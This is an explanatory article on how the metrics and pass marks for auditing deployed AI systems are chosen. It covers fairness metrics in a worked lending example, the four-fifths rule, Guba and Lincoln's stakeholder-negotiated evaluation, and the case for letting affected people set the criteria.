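# Stakeholder-negotiated success criteria in evaluating deployed AI systems

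## What an AI audit measures and where its pass marks come from

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system against an expectation of how it should perform. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, informs criminal sentencing, recommends videos and transcribes speech. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against "articulated expectations", done for the purpose of accountability. Independent here means separate from the team that built the system, so an auditor may still work for the same company.

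A behaviour audit is a systematic test of what a deployed AI system does, carried out to hold someone accountable for it. The auditor typically feeds the system inputs, collects the outputs and looks for patterns of error or bias. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) lists other methods, including code review, data donated by real users, and "sock puppets", which are fake accounts that imitate users.

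A stakeholder is anyone with something to gain or lose from the system, including its owner, its operators and the people it affects. Affected people are those subject to the system's decisions or outputs, whether or not they use it or chose it. When a bank buys software to score loan applications, the bank, its loan officers and the applicants are all stakeholders. Only the applicants are affected people, and most of them will never see the software.

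Every behaviour audit requires three choices. The first is a criterion, a stated quality that a system must have to count as good, such as equal treatment of two groups. The second is a metric, the formula or procedure that turns the criterion into a number. The third is a threshold, the value of the metric at which the system passes or fails. People often treat these as a single choice. Birhane and colleagues call one stage of the audit standards identification, and note that its product can be as vague as a list of principles or as precise as a numerical cut-off. A company that publishes a principle of fairness has supplied only a criterion. Whoever later picks the metric and threshold may have more influence over the verdict than whoever wrote the principle.

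### One lender, three metrics

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to approve or refuse loans. A thousand people apply, half from group A and half from group B. An applicant is "creditworthy" if they would repay the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 300 | 200 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 240 | 160 |
| Other applicants approved | 40 | 60 |
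| Total approved | 280 | 220 |

Even if everyone involved accepts the same criterion, that the system should treat the two groups equally, they still have to choose a metric. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, count more than 20 in popular use, and just three are enough to cause problems. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the system approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant is creditworthy, G is the applicant's group, and P(x | y) is the share of cases with x among those with y.

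Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, asks whether the system approves the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The approval rate is 280/500, or 56%, in group A and 220/500, or 44%, in group B. An auditor can report the disparity as a gap of 12 percentage points or as a ratio, 44/56 = 0.79. The lender narrowly fails the "four-fifths rule", a common threshold that requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The choice of measure matters because approval rates of 96% and 84% would also be 12 points apart, but their ratio of 0.88 would pass.

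Equal opportunity looks only at applicants who deserve a loan and asks whether the system approves the same share of them in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The figures are 240/300 and 160/200. Both are 80%, so the lender passes with no gap at all.

The third metric turns that question round. It starts from the people whom the system approved and asks what share of them were in fact creditworthy:

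P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Luo and colleagues call this the outcome test. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists it as positive predictive value parity or predictive parity, and notes that police forecasters call the same quantity the "hit rate". For the lender, it is 240/280 (86%) in group A and 160/220 (73%) in group B, a gap of 13 points. The meaning of this gap is also open to dispute. It could show leniency, since the lender took more chances on group B, or it could equally show harm to group B, where 60 people now hold loans they will not manage to repay, against 40 in group A.

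### Why the data cannot pick the metric

It is tempting to think that a better system would pass all three. Usually it could not. Among applicants who are not creditworthy, the system approves 40 of 200 in group A and 60 of 300 in group B, which is 20% each time. So it makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate in both groups, and satisfies a stricter standard called equalized odds. The two groups differ only in their base rates, the share of creditworthy applicants: 60% in A and 40% in B. The approval rate in any group is

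0.8 × (share creditworthy) + 0.2 × (share not creditworthy)

and the gap between the groups is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12, the 12 points found above. As long as the error rates stay equal, that gap closes only if the base rates become equal or if the system approves good and bad risks at the same rate, in which case it is useless as a credit score. The gap in the outcome test is almost as stubborn. It closes if the base rates match, or if the system never approves anyone who will fail to repay. Chouldechova proved the general result in 2017, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) draws the practical lesson that a study reporting a single metric can hide the trade-off its readers most need to see.

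The lender could still pass the four-fifths rule by changing a few decisions. Approving four more people in group B would raise its approval rate to 44.8%, exactly four-fifths of group A's 56%. If those four are creditworthy, the system would approve 82% of creditworthy applicants in B and 80% in A, opening a small gap in equal opportunity. If they are not, equal opportunity would be unchanged, but the result on the outcome test would get worse. The lender could also bring the ratio to 0.8 by refusing five people in group A whom it would have approved, without approving anyone else in group B.

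Stakeholders may prefer different metrics. Someone who thinks that past exclusion from credit explains the difference in base rates has a reason to prefer demographic parity, because the other two metrics take that difference as given. A creditworthy applicant worried about a wrongful refusal will care most about equal opportunity. The lender's creditors may want an approval to carry the same risk whoever receives it. These people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which metric should decide, because they disagree about what the lender owes to whom, which the table doesn't measure.

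Practical limits also lead auditors to favour some metrics. Comparing approval rates requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. Measuring equal opportunity requires knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid, and a real lender never finds that out. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies auditors who see only a system's yes-or-no decisions and others who see the underlying scores. Neither kind of access reveals who would have repaid. Auditors who lack data may well choose a metric because they can calculate it, which is a poor reason to choose one.

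### The four-fifths rule as a pass mark

The 0.8 threshold comes from US guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978. Under the text published by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer can then defend the procedure by showing that it validly predicts job performance. Smaller differences may also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers.

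Small numbers are a problem for any threshold. If the invented lender had only 25 applicants in each group and approved 14 in A and 11 in B, the rates would still be 56% and 44%. The lender would still fail, but because of a difference of three people, which could easily be luck. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes standard practice as picking a metric, computing one number and comparing it with a fixed threshold. He objects that this raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size. These tests would improve the measurement, but auditors would still have to decide which disparity to test for.

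Researchers now use the four-fifths rule beyond employment, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* calls it a general convention in fairness research. Its official standing is weakening, however. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning unequal results regardless of intent, are unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC projected it would rescind the 1978 guidelines in November, effective January 2027. The statute behind them still allows private plaintiffs and state agencies to bring disparate-impact claims.

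The EEOC's rule never covered lending, where the regulator has moved further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) credit regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unequal results without intent to discriminate. In April 2026 the bureau removed the test and stated that the federal credit discrimination act does not recognise such liability. On that reading, the invented lender's ratio of 0.79 would not by itself break the act. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

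### Who chooses now

Regulators set some pass marks and can withdraw them, but they do not set most of them. Luo and colleagues find that AI experts often lead the choice of metric without input from other stakeholders, and that there are no universal standards for thresholds. Many of these experts work for the developers whose systems are being tested.

Auditors also choose standards, and how freely they do so depends on who hired them. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company under audit, even when it is an outside firm. Internal auditors typically test for compliance with company or industry expectations, and the company usually selects and pays them. External auditors, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no contract. They pick their own targets and standards but struggle to get access to the systems. Diakopoulos adds that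 an auditor's expectations can also come from standards bodies and published ethical principles.

Courts may end up choosing a fairness metric out of habit. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) examines how a plaintiff with few resources could prove that a less discriminatory model was available. It adopts demographic parity partly because courts are likely to do the same, since selection rates are already used in US practice, from the 1978 rule to New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The paper calls the right choice of metric "context-dependent and highly debated".

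The people an AI system affects are largely missing from this list. They can complain, sue, or send a comment to a regulator, but in most audits nobody asks them what criteria the system should have to meet.

Readers of an audit often cannot tell who made these choices, either. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, published between 2023 and 2025, on frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Twelve reports included details of the evaluators' expertise, three described their background, and 17 gave no information about how they were selected and paid. These figures measure disclosure, and the tests themselves may have been sound. But Staufer and colleagues also note that companies have strong incentives to game audits and that the standards in an audit rest on "subjective human values", so readers have good reason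 to want to know whose values those are.

### What an audit can make happen

An audit produces information that can show a regulator that a company broke a rule, give a refused applicant grounds for a challenge, or lead a developer to fix a product. Diakopoulos stresses that regulators, courts, civil society or the public have to understand the findings and act on them for an audit to have any effect. Audits also miss some harms that build up over years or are hard to measure.

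Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, civil society, government, consultancies and law firms. They conclude that only a subset of audits lead to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that concrete results such as a recall, a redesign or a ban are fairly uncommon. Changing who sets the criteria could therefore improve an audit without changing the system, if nobody has to act on the verdict.

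### Who should choose

If the data cannot determine the metric or the pass mark, some person or institution must choose them, and there are four main views on who should. The first is that affected people should negotiate them with the other stakeholders. Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln developed a method for this, constructivist evaluation, in 1989, without AI in mind. The second is that law or a technical standard should fix the criteria before the audit begins, so that no party can bargain its way to a pass. The third is that nobody should negotiate until power is more equal, because a company that controls the data, the agenda and the invitations will get the criteria it wants. The fourth is a compromise in which fixed safety thresholds limit risk or dangerous capability, and stakeholders may negotiate anything above that minimum but cannot lower it.

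## How constructivist evaluation works

Constructivist evaluation began as a way of judging school programmes and public services. Guba and Lincoln (2001), in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*, condensed their 1989 book on the method into a list of duties and steps. The name comes from their view that people construct an understanding of a programme from the information and values they have. A headteacher, a parent and a funder may hold three different "constructions" of the same school. The evaluator introduces each of them to the others' constructions and helps them negotiate towards a shared account of the school, including what would make it good.

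### Stake's responsive evaluation

Robert Stake, an education researcher at the University of Illinois, had already moved in this direction. In *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation* (Stake, 1975), first given as a talk in Gothenburg in 1973, he criticised what he called preordinate evaluation, in which the evaluator starts from the programme's stated goals, picks objective tests and measures whether the programme met the goals. In his alternative, responsive evaluation, the evaluator looks more at what the programme does than at what it is intended to do, answers its audiences' questions, and reports success and failure in terms of the differing values of the people involved.

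Stake estimated how preordinate and responsive evaluators would divide their time. A preordinate evaluator would spend 5% on observing the programme and 30% on preparing instruments such as tests. A responsive evaluator would spend 30% on observing, 15% on preparing instruments and 15% on gathering people's judgments, a task missing from the preordinate plan. When Stake and a colleague evaluated an institute in Minneapolis and St Paul, they organised the work around questions such as why so few students stayed for the afternoon.

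Stake still left the choice of criteria to the evaluator. He also recommended the preordinate approach when it matters whether a programme reached certain goals or kept certain promises, because measurements planned in advance are likely to be more objective and reliable. That recommendation applies to much of AI auditing, since auditors often want to know whether a company's system does what the company promised.

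### Four generations and three complaints

Guba and Lincoln went further and gave the choice of criteria to the stakeholders. They present this as the fourth generation in a history of evaluation. Moreau and Clarkin (2012), in *Thinking beyond Measurement, Description and Judgment*, trace the first generation, measurement, to the early 1900s, when researchers borrowed from scientific management and measured the attributes of schoolchildren. The second generation, description, set out a programme's strengths and weaknesses against its stated objectives. In the third, the evaluator became a judge and needed a standard; i2Insights' *What transdisciplinary researchers should know about evaluation* dates this to the end of the 1960s. In the fourth, negotiation, the evaluator brokers between stakeholders who want different criteria.

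An auditor who calculates a lender's approval ratio and fails the lender under the four-fifths rule is doing third-generation evaluation. The history of these generations is partisan, since the people telling it favoured the approach they placed last, and evaluators still use the earlier ones. Moreau and Clarkin, who apply the scheme to children's hospitals, find evaluators there still relying on waiting times, standardised care plans and best-practice guidelines.

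Guba and Lincoln make three complaints about earlier generations of evaluation. The first is managerialism, meaning that evaluations favour the client who pays, shield managers from blame and disempower everyone else. Stake had already observed that evaluators are often rewarded much more for a favourable report than for an unfavourable one, and admitted that many of them, himself included, dwell on the measures most likely to show success. The second complaint is that earlier evaluators didn't accommodate different values, so one group's idea of success was applied to everyone. Both complaints fit AI audits in which the company picks the auditor and the auditor picks the fairness metric. The third complaint, that earlier evaluators were overcommitted to the scientific paradigm, is a claim about knowledge itself and is much easier to dispute.

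### The contract and the search for stakeholders

A constructivist evaluation starts with a contract, partly because clients tend to expect a fixed design, which this kind of evaluation doesn't have. The contract names the client, so that other stakeholders know who already has power and an interest in the result. It guarantees access to records and people. It also states whether the evaluation concerns merit, the intrinsic quality of a thing, or worth, its usefulness in a particular place. A speech-transcription system could have high merit and still be worth little to a clinic whose patients speak a dialect it handles badly.

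The client and the stakeholder groups also accept certain conditions. They must act with integrity, be minimally able to communicate, share power, consider change, reconsider their own values and commit the necessary time and energy. Guba and Lincoln concede that people sometimes make such commitments falsely, and that the communication condition may exclude children and people with mental disabilities or psychosis, any of whom may be subject to what is being evaluated. The remaining steps begin only when all parties are satisfied with the contract, so a client who refuses to share power can stop the process before it starts.

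The evaluator then looks for everyone with a stake in the programme, including its "victims" as well as its beneficiaries. This search continues throughout the evaluation. Stakeholders define their own stakes, which might be money, status or the risk of exploitation. Some will stay away because they fear retaliation from more powerful groups, so the evaluator has to reconstruct their likely position from informants, documents or old legal cases. For an AI system that scores loan applications, the evaluator could have to do a lot of this reconstruction, because many applicants may not know that the software exists.

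### Circles, claims, concerns and issues

Next the evaluator forms circles of 10 to 12 people, with each circle drawn from one stakeholder group. Guba and Lincoln call the process within these circles the hermeneutic dialectic. "Hermeneutic" refers to interpreting what people mean, and "dialectic" to setting their accounts against one another. Lennan used the method at an English cancer centre and ran each circle as a chain of interviews (*Non-medical prescribing of chemotherapy*, 2014). She asked the first person to speak freely and wrote up the themes. The second person also spoke freely, then commented on the first person's themes, and Lennan merged the two accounts before interviewing the third. After the last interview, the group met to agree a collective view.

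The circles produce three kinds of statement. A claim is an assertion in the programme's favour, a concern is an assertion against it, and an issue is a matter on which reasonable people may disagree. In Moreau and Clarkin's examples from group speech therapy for children, a claim might be that the group relieves families' isolation, a concern might be that each family gets too little time alone with the therapist, and an issue might be whether parents should join in or just observe. These statements serve the same purpose as criteria in an ordinary audit. Parents who complain about too little time have implied a standard for good therapy, though they have not yet said how much time would be enough.

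Once a group agrees on an item, the evaluator takes it out of the discussion and keeps it for the report, along with any action the group wants. The group helps rank the remaining items, because an evaluator who ranked them alone could push some stakeholders' concerns to the bottom. For the highest-ranked items, the evaluator gathers information, carries out special studies if necessary, and trains people who cannot yet use the results. The method allows both quantitative and qualitative evidence.

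Some disputes end at this point. Suppose applicants to the hypothetical lender say the system approves a smaller share of group B, and the lender's staff doubt it. Checking the lender's approval rates settles that dispute, but the question of whether the rates should be equal goes on the agenda for negotiation.

### Negotiating across groups

Each circle then chooses representatives, who form a new circle and repeat the process across groups. The talks may be confrontational. Guba and Lincoln think some items will almost certainly remain unresolved, and they consider the negotiation successful only if it produces steps for action.

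The evaluator then writes a report, or several for different groups, usually as a case study detailed enough for readers to feel what it is like to be in the programme. The report includes judgments, conclusions and recommendations only where the relevant stakeholders agree on them. According to the checklist, constructivist evaluations "are never completed; they pause", and anything the stakeholders have not agreed on waits for another round.

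The checklist never requires anyone to choose a metric or a threshold. A circle could choose them while working through an issue, but Guba and Lincoln don't explain how, and an AI auditor using the method would have to add that step.

### Tests of quality

Guba and Lincoln reject the evaluation profession's usual standards as products of a different philosophy and offer two sets of tests instead. The first four tests in the table parallel conventional scientific standards, and the other five, which they call authenticity criteria, come from constructivism.

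| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Credibility (in place of internal validity) | Did the evaluator spend long enough on site, look for cases that did not fit, and take interpretations back to stakeholders for checking? |
| Transferability (external validity) | Does the report give readers enough detail to judge whether the findings might apply in their own setting? |
| Dependability (reliability) | Can an outside auditor follow the decisions about method and see the reasons for them? |
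| Confirmability (objectivity) | Can an outside auditor trace the data and assertions to their sources? |
| Fairness | Did the evaluation find all the competing views and take them into account? |
| Ontological authenticity | Did each person's own understanding become better informed? |
| Educative authenticity | Did people come to understand one another's views, even if they grew no more tolerant of them? |
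| Catalytic authenticity | Did the evaluation prompt action? |
| Tactical authenticity | Did people gain the power to take that action? |

Tactical authenticity would be a hard standard for most AI audits to meet. An audit could measure a lender's error rates perfectly and still fall short if it left refused applicants with no way to challenge a decision.

The list is weaker on accuracy. The credibility checks could turn up a mistake, but no test checks the stakeholders' agreed conclusions directly against an independent measurement. If all the stakeholders wrongly believe that a system rarely makes errors, their evaluation might pass all nine. Guba and Lincoln reply that errors are unlikely to survive when many stakeholders challenge each piece of information as it arrives. That is plausible for things stakeholders can see for themselves, but a refused applicant, who can describe the refusal,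 cannot tell from one case how often the system is wrong.

### Does the method need relativism?

Guba and Lincoln's method assumes that human sense-making is independent of any "foundational reality", so there can be no objective truth. In their view, what counts as true depends solely on the information and sophistication of the people making the assertion. They deny that this means "anything goes", and point to their quality tests. They also warn evaluators not to mix paradigms. They argue that data from a conventional scientific study carry an undeserved "hard and fast character", and that an evaluator who treats the data that way undermines the whole evaluation.

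This relativism, taken literally, would put an AI auditor in an odd position. If the lender's log shows 280 approvals among 500 applicants, negotiation cannot change that number to 290. The procedure itself seems to rely on such facts, because the evaluator collects information to support or refute what people have said. A relativist can answer that information only changes people's minds, and that a claim is refuted when everyone has dropped it. But that answer makes it hard to explain why the evaluator should provide accurate information rather than persuasive falsehoods.

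The procedure needs only the weaker premise that people hold different values and no expert is entitled to settle those differences for them. A person can accept this and still believe that approvals can be counted. Jennifer Greene, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, suggests that Guba and Lincoln's open commitment to particular values may have been a more significant contribution than their constructivist worldview.

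House and Howe (2000), in *Deliberative Democratic Evaluation Checklist*, show that an evaluator can do without the relativism. They too want all relevant interests included and extensive dialogue with stakeholders, but they write that "not all value claims are equally defensible". Their evaluator need not accept any view at face value and remains responsible for the validity of the conclusions.

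House and Howe's approach differs from Guba and Lincoln's when stakeholders agree on something that the evidence contradicts. House and Howe's evaluator would have to report the contradiction as a finding. Guba and Lincoln's evaluator could present the evidence to the stakeholders, but could include a judgment in the report only if the relevant stakeholders accepted it. An AI audit could reasonably follow House and Howe on what the system does and Guba and Lincoln on what it ought to do. Guba and Lincoln would reject this combination for mixing paradigms, but nothing in their sequence of steps would prevent it from working.

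### What the method costs

Guba and Lincoln acknowledge that the method is laborious and repetitive, and often becomes adversarial. Evaluators cannot specify the design in advance, so they have to guess the budget and staffing. They also have to educate stakeholders and speak up for those who need it while avoiding favouritism, and these roles can conflict.

Constructivist evaluators also deny that an evaluation can yield reliable generalisations or solutions that work everywhere. This may be the most awkward drawback for AI. A company often sells one system to many customers, and a regulator who wants to compare two lenders needs to give both the same test. Constructivist evaluators would produce a separate account in each place and leave readers to decide how far it applies to them.

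### What happened when people tried it

For ten years after the book appeared, evaluators argued about the method mostly in hypothetical terms. Huebner and Betts (1999), in *Examining fourth generation evaluation*, found that few people, if any, had tested it in practice. They used it as one of the first steps in a youth development collaboration between a university and its community. The process involved several stakeholder groups, exposed people to other perspectives and built early support for later programmes. But they had difficulty defining who the stakeholders were and providing evidence that anyone had been educated or empowered, which is the kind of evidence that three of the five authenticity tests depend on.

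Huebner (1995) had earlier applied the method to the same subject in *A constructivist approach to evaluation methodology*. She worked with 20 teenagers, parents, school staff and other community members in a city in the south-western United States. They agreed that positive youth development means helping young people develop competence, along with attitudes and qualities associated with resilience. This agreement is encouraging, but it was easier to reach because the participants were discussing a concept before any programme existed, so they had no one's performance to judge and no pass mark to set.

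Lennan gave the method a harder test in her chemotherapy clinic, which handled more than 7,500 attendances a year and whose staff disagreed about whether nurses and pharmacists should prescribe chemotherapy. She interviewed about two dozen doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers. Eleven people took part in single-profession meetings, and seven, none of them managers, came to the final joint meeting. She left patients out because she wanted professionals' views first and because earlier research had found that patients struggled to imagine a different model of care.

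The seven agreed on a model in which patients would see a doctor and a nurse at alternate visits. One doctor had insisted that anyone who prescribed chemotherapy must attend the meetings where specialists plan each patient's treatment. He missed the final session but afterwards conceded that he was alone in this view. Other results were less reassuring. The group decided that nurses were the obvious people to take on prescribing, and the only pharmacist in the room did not object, although Lennan knew that the pharmacists wanted the role too. A year earlier the nurses had been willing to accept a restricted list of drugs, but now they resented the idea. Above all, each consultant remained free to ignore the agreed model, and Lennan quotes a critic of the method who says that "consensus does not equal commitment".

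In Brazil, Pini, Nacamura and colleagues (2023) included patients in *Assessment of the Psychosocial Care Center multidisciplinary team*. After 95 hours of observation at a small-town mental health centre, the lead researcher interviewed 11 service users and six relatives, each of whom named the next person to interview. The two groups then held separate negotiation sessions, one with eight users that lasted just under two hours and one with four families that lasted about an hour and a half. The findings strongly favoured the centre's staff. This may be fair, but it may also reflect how participants were chosen. Staff had helped to identify the first family as one closely involved in treatment, and people can easily nominate others who think as they do.

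Neither trial had patients and professionals meet to negotiate. Lennan brought different groups together but did not include patients, while Pini and colleagues included patients but held no meeting between groups. Neither trial ran a conventional evaluation for comparison, so we cannot tell whether negotiation led to better judgments than an ordinary evaluator would have reached. Another Brazilian study, *Stigma and prejudice*, recruited drug users, relatives and staff, and its researchers spent 189 hours on preliminary observation, which gives some idea of the work involved.

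Dropping constructivism's relativism does not make clients more willing to share control. Howe and Ashcraft (2005), in *Deliberative Democratic Evaluation*, describe a year-long evaluation of school choice in Boulder, Colorado, based on House and Howe's principles. The evaluators proposed to join a community deliberation on school choice from start to finish. The school district, which had commissioned them, declined, saying that "objective" research had to be independent of the district and its board. The evaluators still gathered the views of more than 700 people through surveys and discussion groups, but they rarely challenged what people said, and most of the deliberation took place after they had reported.

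Few evaluators have used Guba and Lincoln's method. Lay and Papadopoulos (2007), in *An exploration of fourth generation evaluation in practice*, wrote that evaluators still rarely favoured it over the conventional scientific approach. Five years later, Moreau and Clarkin could cite only a few examples in health care, including a nursing course in northern Canada and a maternity service, though they suspected that medical journals were rejecting such studies. Tchamba, who used the method with nine physician assistants, calls it "often misunderstood and seldom used" in *Theories of Eval TIG Week*. Lennan, however, thought it was growing in popularity.

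Stakeholders also take part in other kinds of evaluation. *Utilizing strategy mapping software for participatory evaluation of crisis management efforts* (2026) defines participatory evaluation as evaluators working with stakeholders before, during and after the study, largely so that people will use the results. Empowerment evaluation gives much of the work to the people in the programme. In *Using Empowerment Evaluation with Youth*, for example, teenagers were co-evaluators of a science outreach scheme. Neither approach requires stakeholders to negotiate the criteria, but evaluators can add this step without adopting the rest of Guba and Lincoln's procedure. For *Free, healthy school lunches in New Zealand* (2025), researchers held a workshop where community members worked out what the lunches were supposed to achieve, and for whom, and helped construct the criteria for judging them.

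## The case for letting affected people set the criteria

Researchers in computer science, psychology and evaluation have argued that the people subject to an AI system should help decide what counts as good performance. Their arguments rest on ordinary claims about goals, values and what different people know, and don't depend on Guba and Lincoln's relativism.

Supporters differ over how much power affected people should have, and an argument for consulting them may not justify giving them a veto. In the weakest version, whoever runs the audit consults them and then decides. A lender might ask refused applicants which mistakes hurt them most and still pick the metric itself. In a stronger version, affected people choose the criteria together with the other stakeholders, and the auditor has to use the result. In the strongest version, a system cannot pass its audit or go into use without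 their consent.

### A good score on the wrong goal

The best-known example in this debate is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. Places were scarce, so the algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

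*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the cost of a patient's care, as its developer intended. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. An auditor checking whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome (calibration) could have passed it. But the health systems were using cost as a stand-in for need, and among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues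 point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to strained relations between Black patients and the health system.

To estimate the effect on patients, they first simulated a fairer cut-off, replacing healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Then they trained new algorithms on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target would therefore have nearly doubled the Black share, but would not alone have raised it to the better-known figure of 46.5%.

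Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, conflate these two calculations, but their main point still holds when the two are separated. They describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warn that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They propose that every important audit establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who receives the benefits and bears the errors, and who can contest the result.

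Under the first question, an auditor would have to name the people who chose the objective, the alternatives they considered and the proxies they used. The third covers burdens, such as delay and paperwork, that an institution shifts onto applicants or patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews. They also want affected communities to have standing to influence a system's objectives before deployment, whereas the EU's AI Act encourages their participation only "where appropriate".

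Disclosure alone might not have helped much in the health case. The developer could have answered truthfully that it predicted cost because cost data were good and its competitors did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind, it too judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The first question can change something only if someone with a reason to object reads the answer and has the power to act on it.

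### Would patients have caught the error?

In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) think affected people would probably have noticed the problem with using cost to measure the need for care. They argue that developers rely on their own experience when they guess at causes, and that whoever chose cost assumed that sicker people always spend more on care. African Americans who had used the US health system could have told them otherwise.

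Their proposed method, community-based system dynamics, teaches people to draw and test models of cause and effect. Participants connect the parts of a problem with arrows, marking each one positive or negative. In a lending example, repayments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher average brings the group more loans, and the new borrowers' repayments and defaults change the average again. Participants can then turn the diagram into a computer simulation and see what happens over several years. With the health algorithm, a participant might have drawn an arrow from poor access to low spending, and then asked how predicting spending would affect people with poor access.

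This is plausible, but Martin and colleagues assert it without testing it, and the successes they cite come from fields such as child health and food supply. Academic researchers found the error, using data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, together with patients' later health. They took the finding to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed it on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. That account describes no role for patients in finding the error or choosing the new target.

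Experts could also have seen the problem earlier. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians involved may have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem. If so, better training might have prevented it. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but their personal contact with patients was not enough to correct the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced.

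The case for negotiation is stronger when the question is what the programme was for. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a "reasonable" prediction target, because the programme aimed partly to save money. The patients whom their cost-based algorithm ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, against 12.1% for those ranked highest on chronic conditions. A hospital that switched targets would reach sicker patients but miss some of the most expensive ones. Data can measure this trade-off, but whether to help the sickest or the costliest patients is a decision about purpose, over which a statistician has no more authority than a patient.

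### When good qualities conflict

The same difficulty arises whenever a system cannot have every quality that people want from it. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) maps these conflicts. It arranges eleven values from published AI ethics principles in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motive, while those on opposite sides tend to conflict. One axis runs from conservation (privacy, security and performance) to openness (transparency and explainability), and the other from universalism (fairness, non-discrimination and the public interest) to individual empowerment (contestability, human control and human agency).

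They then break each value into more specific criteria, and each criterion into "manifestations", or things an assessor can look for. Some manifestations are metrics, such as false positive rates in each group, and others are practices or documents. Privacy, for instance, includes consent to the use of data and the right to erase it, so an assessor could look for a written declaration of consent or a way to lodge a complaint.

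Yurrita and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical system that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. Its developers want to explain refusals and also protect applicants' medical records. Some explanation methods compare an applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's records. More technical skill might reduce the conflict, but somebody still has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much explanation. Yurrita and colleagues say that developers, auditors, domain experts (here doctors and an insurance specialist) and the people subject to the decisions should negotiate that tradeoff. To make the discussion possible, they match each group with information it can use. Developers might get software that calculates how an applicant would have to differ to be accepted, while applicants might get a plain explanation of why they were refused.

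The framework is better at exposing conflicts than at settling them. It sets no thresholds, and its designers acknowledge that explaining a system does not resolve disagreements about it. They also acknowledge that the framework's validity is still untested. The order of its steps also weakens the role of affected people. The team selects values, criteria and manifestations in the first three steps and identifies the stakeholders in the fourth. In the insurance example, the developers decide to focus on privacy and explainability before they identify applicants as stakeholders. Applicants who cared most about being able to challenge a refusal would have to reopen that decision.

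Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that the community a system will affect must determine whether it does social good. They object to adding up everyone's gains and losses because this favours majorities and can hide serious harm to a small group. A contact-tracing app, for example, might benefit public health overall while some people lose far more privacy than others. They instead use the capabilities approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, to assess whether people have real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. Communities would define which opportunities matter to them.

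Even this leaves one criterion outside the community's control. For Bondi and colleagues, a project does social good only if it takes steps towards empowering all members of the affected community. A project that sacrificed a minority would fail that test even if a majority had sincerely voted for it. The restriction is sensible, but accepting it means accepting that some criteria should hold whatever the participants decide.

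The argument from values also has a gap. Experts' lack of special authority over a value judgment doesn't show that affected people should make it. An elected legislature could make it instead, and would also represent the taxpayers who fund a welfare system and the patients who might need a hospital place next year. Supporters of negotiation therefore need a reason to think that other people will judge badly on behalf of those affected.

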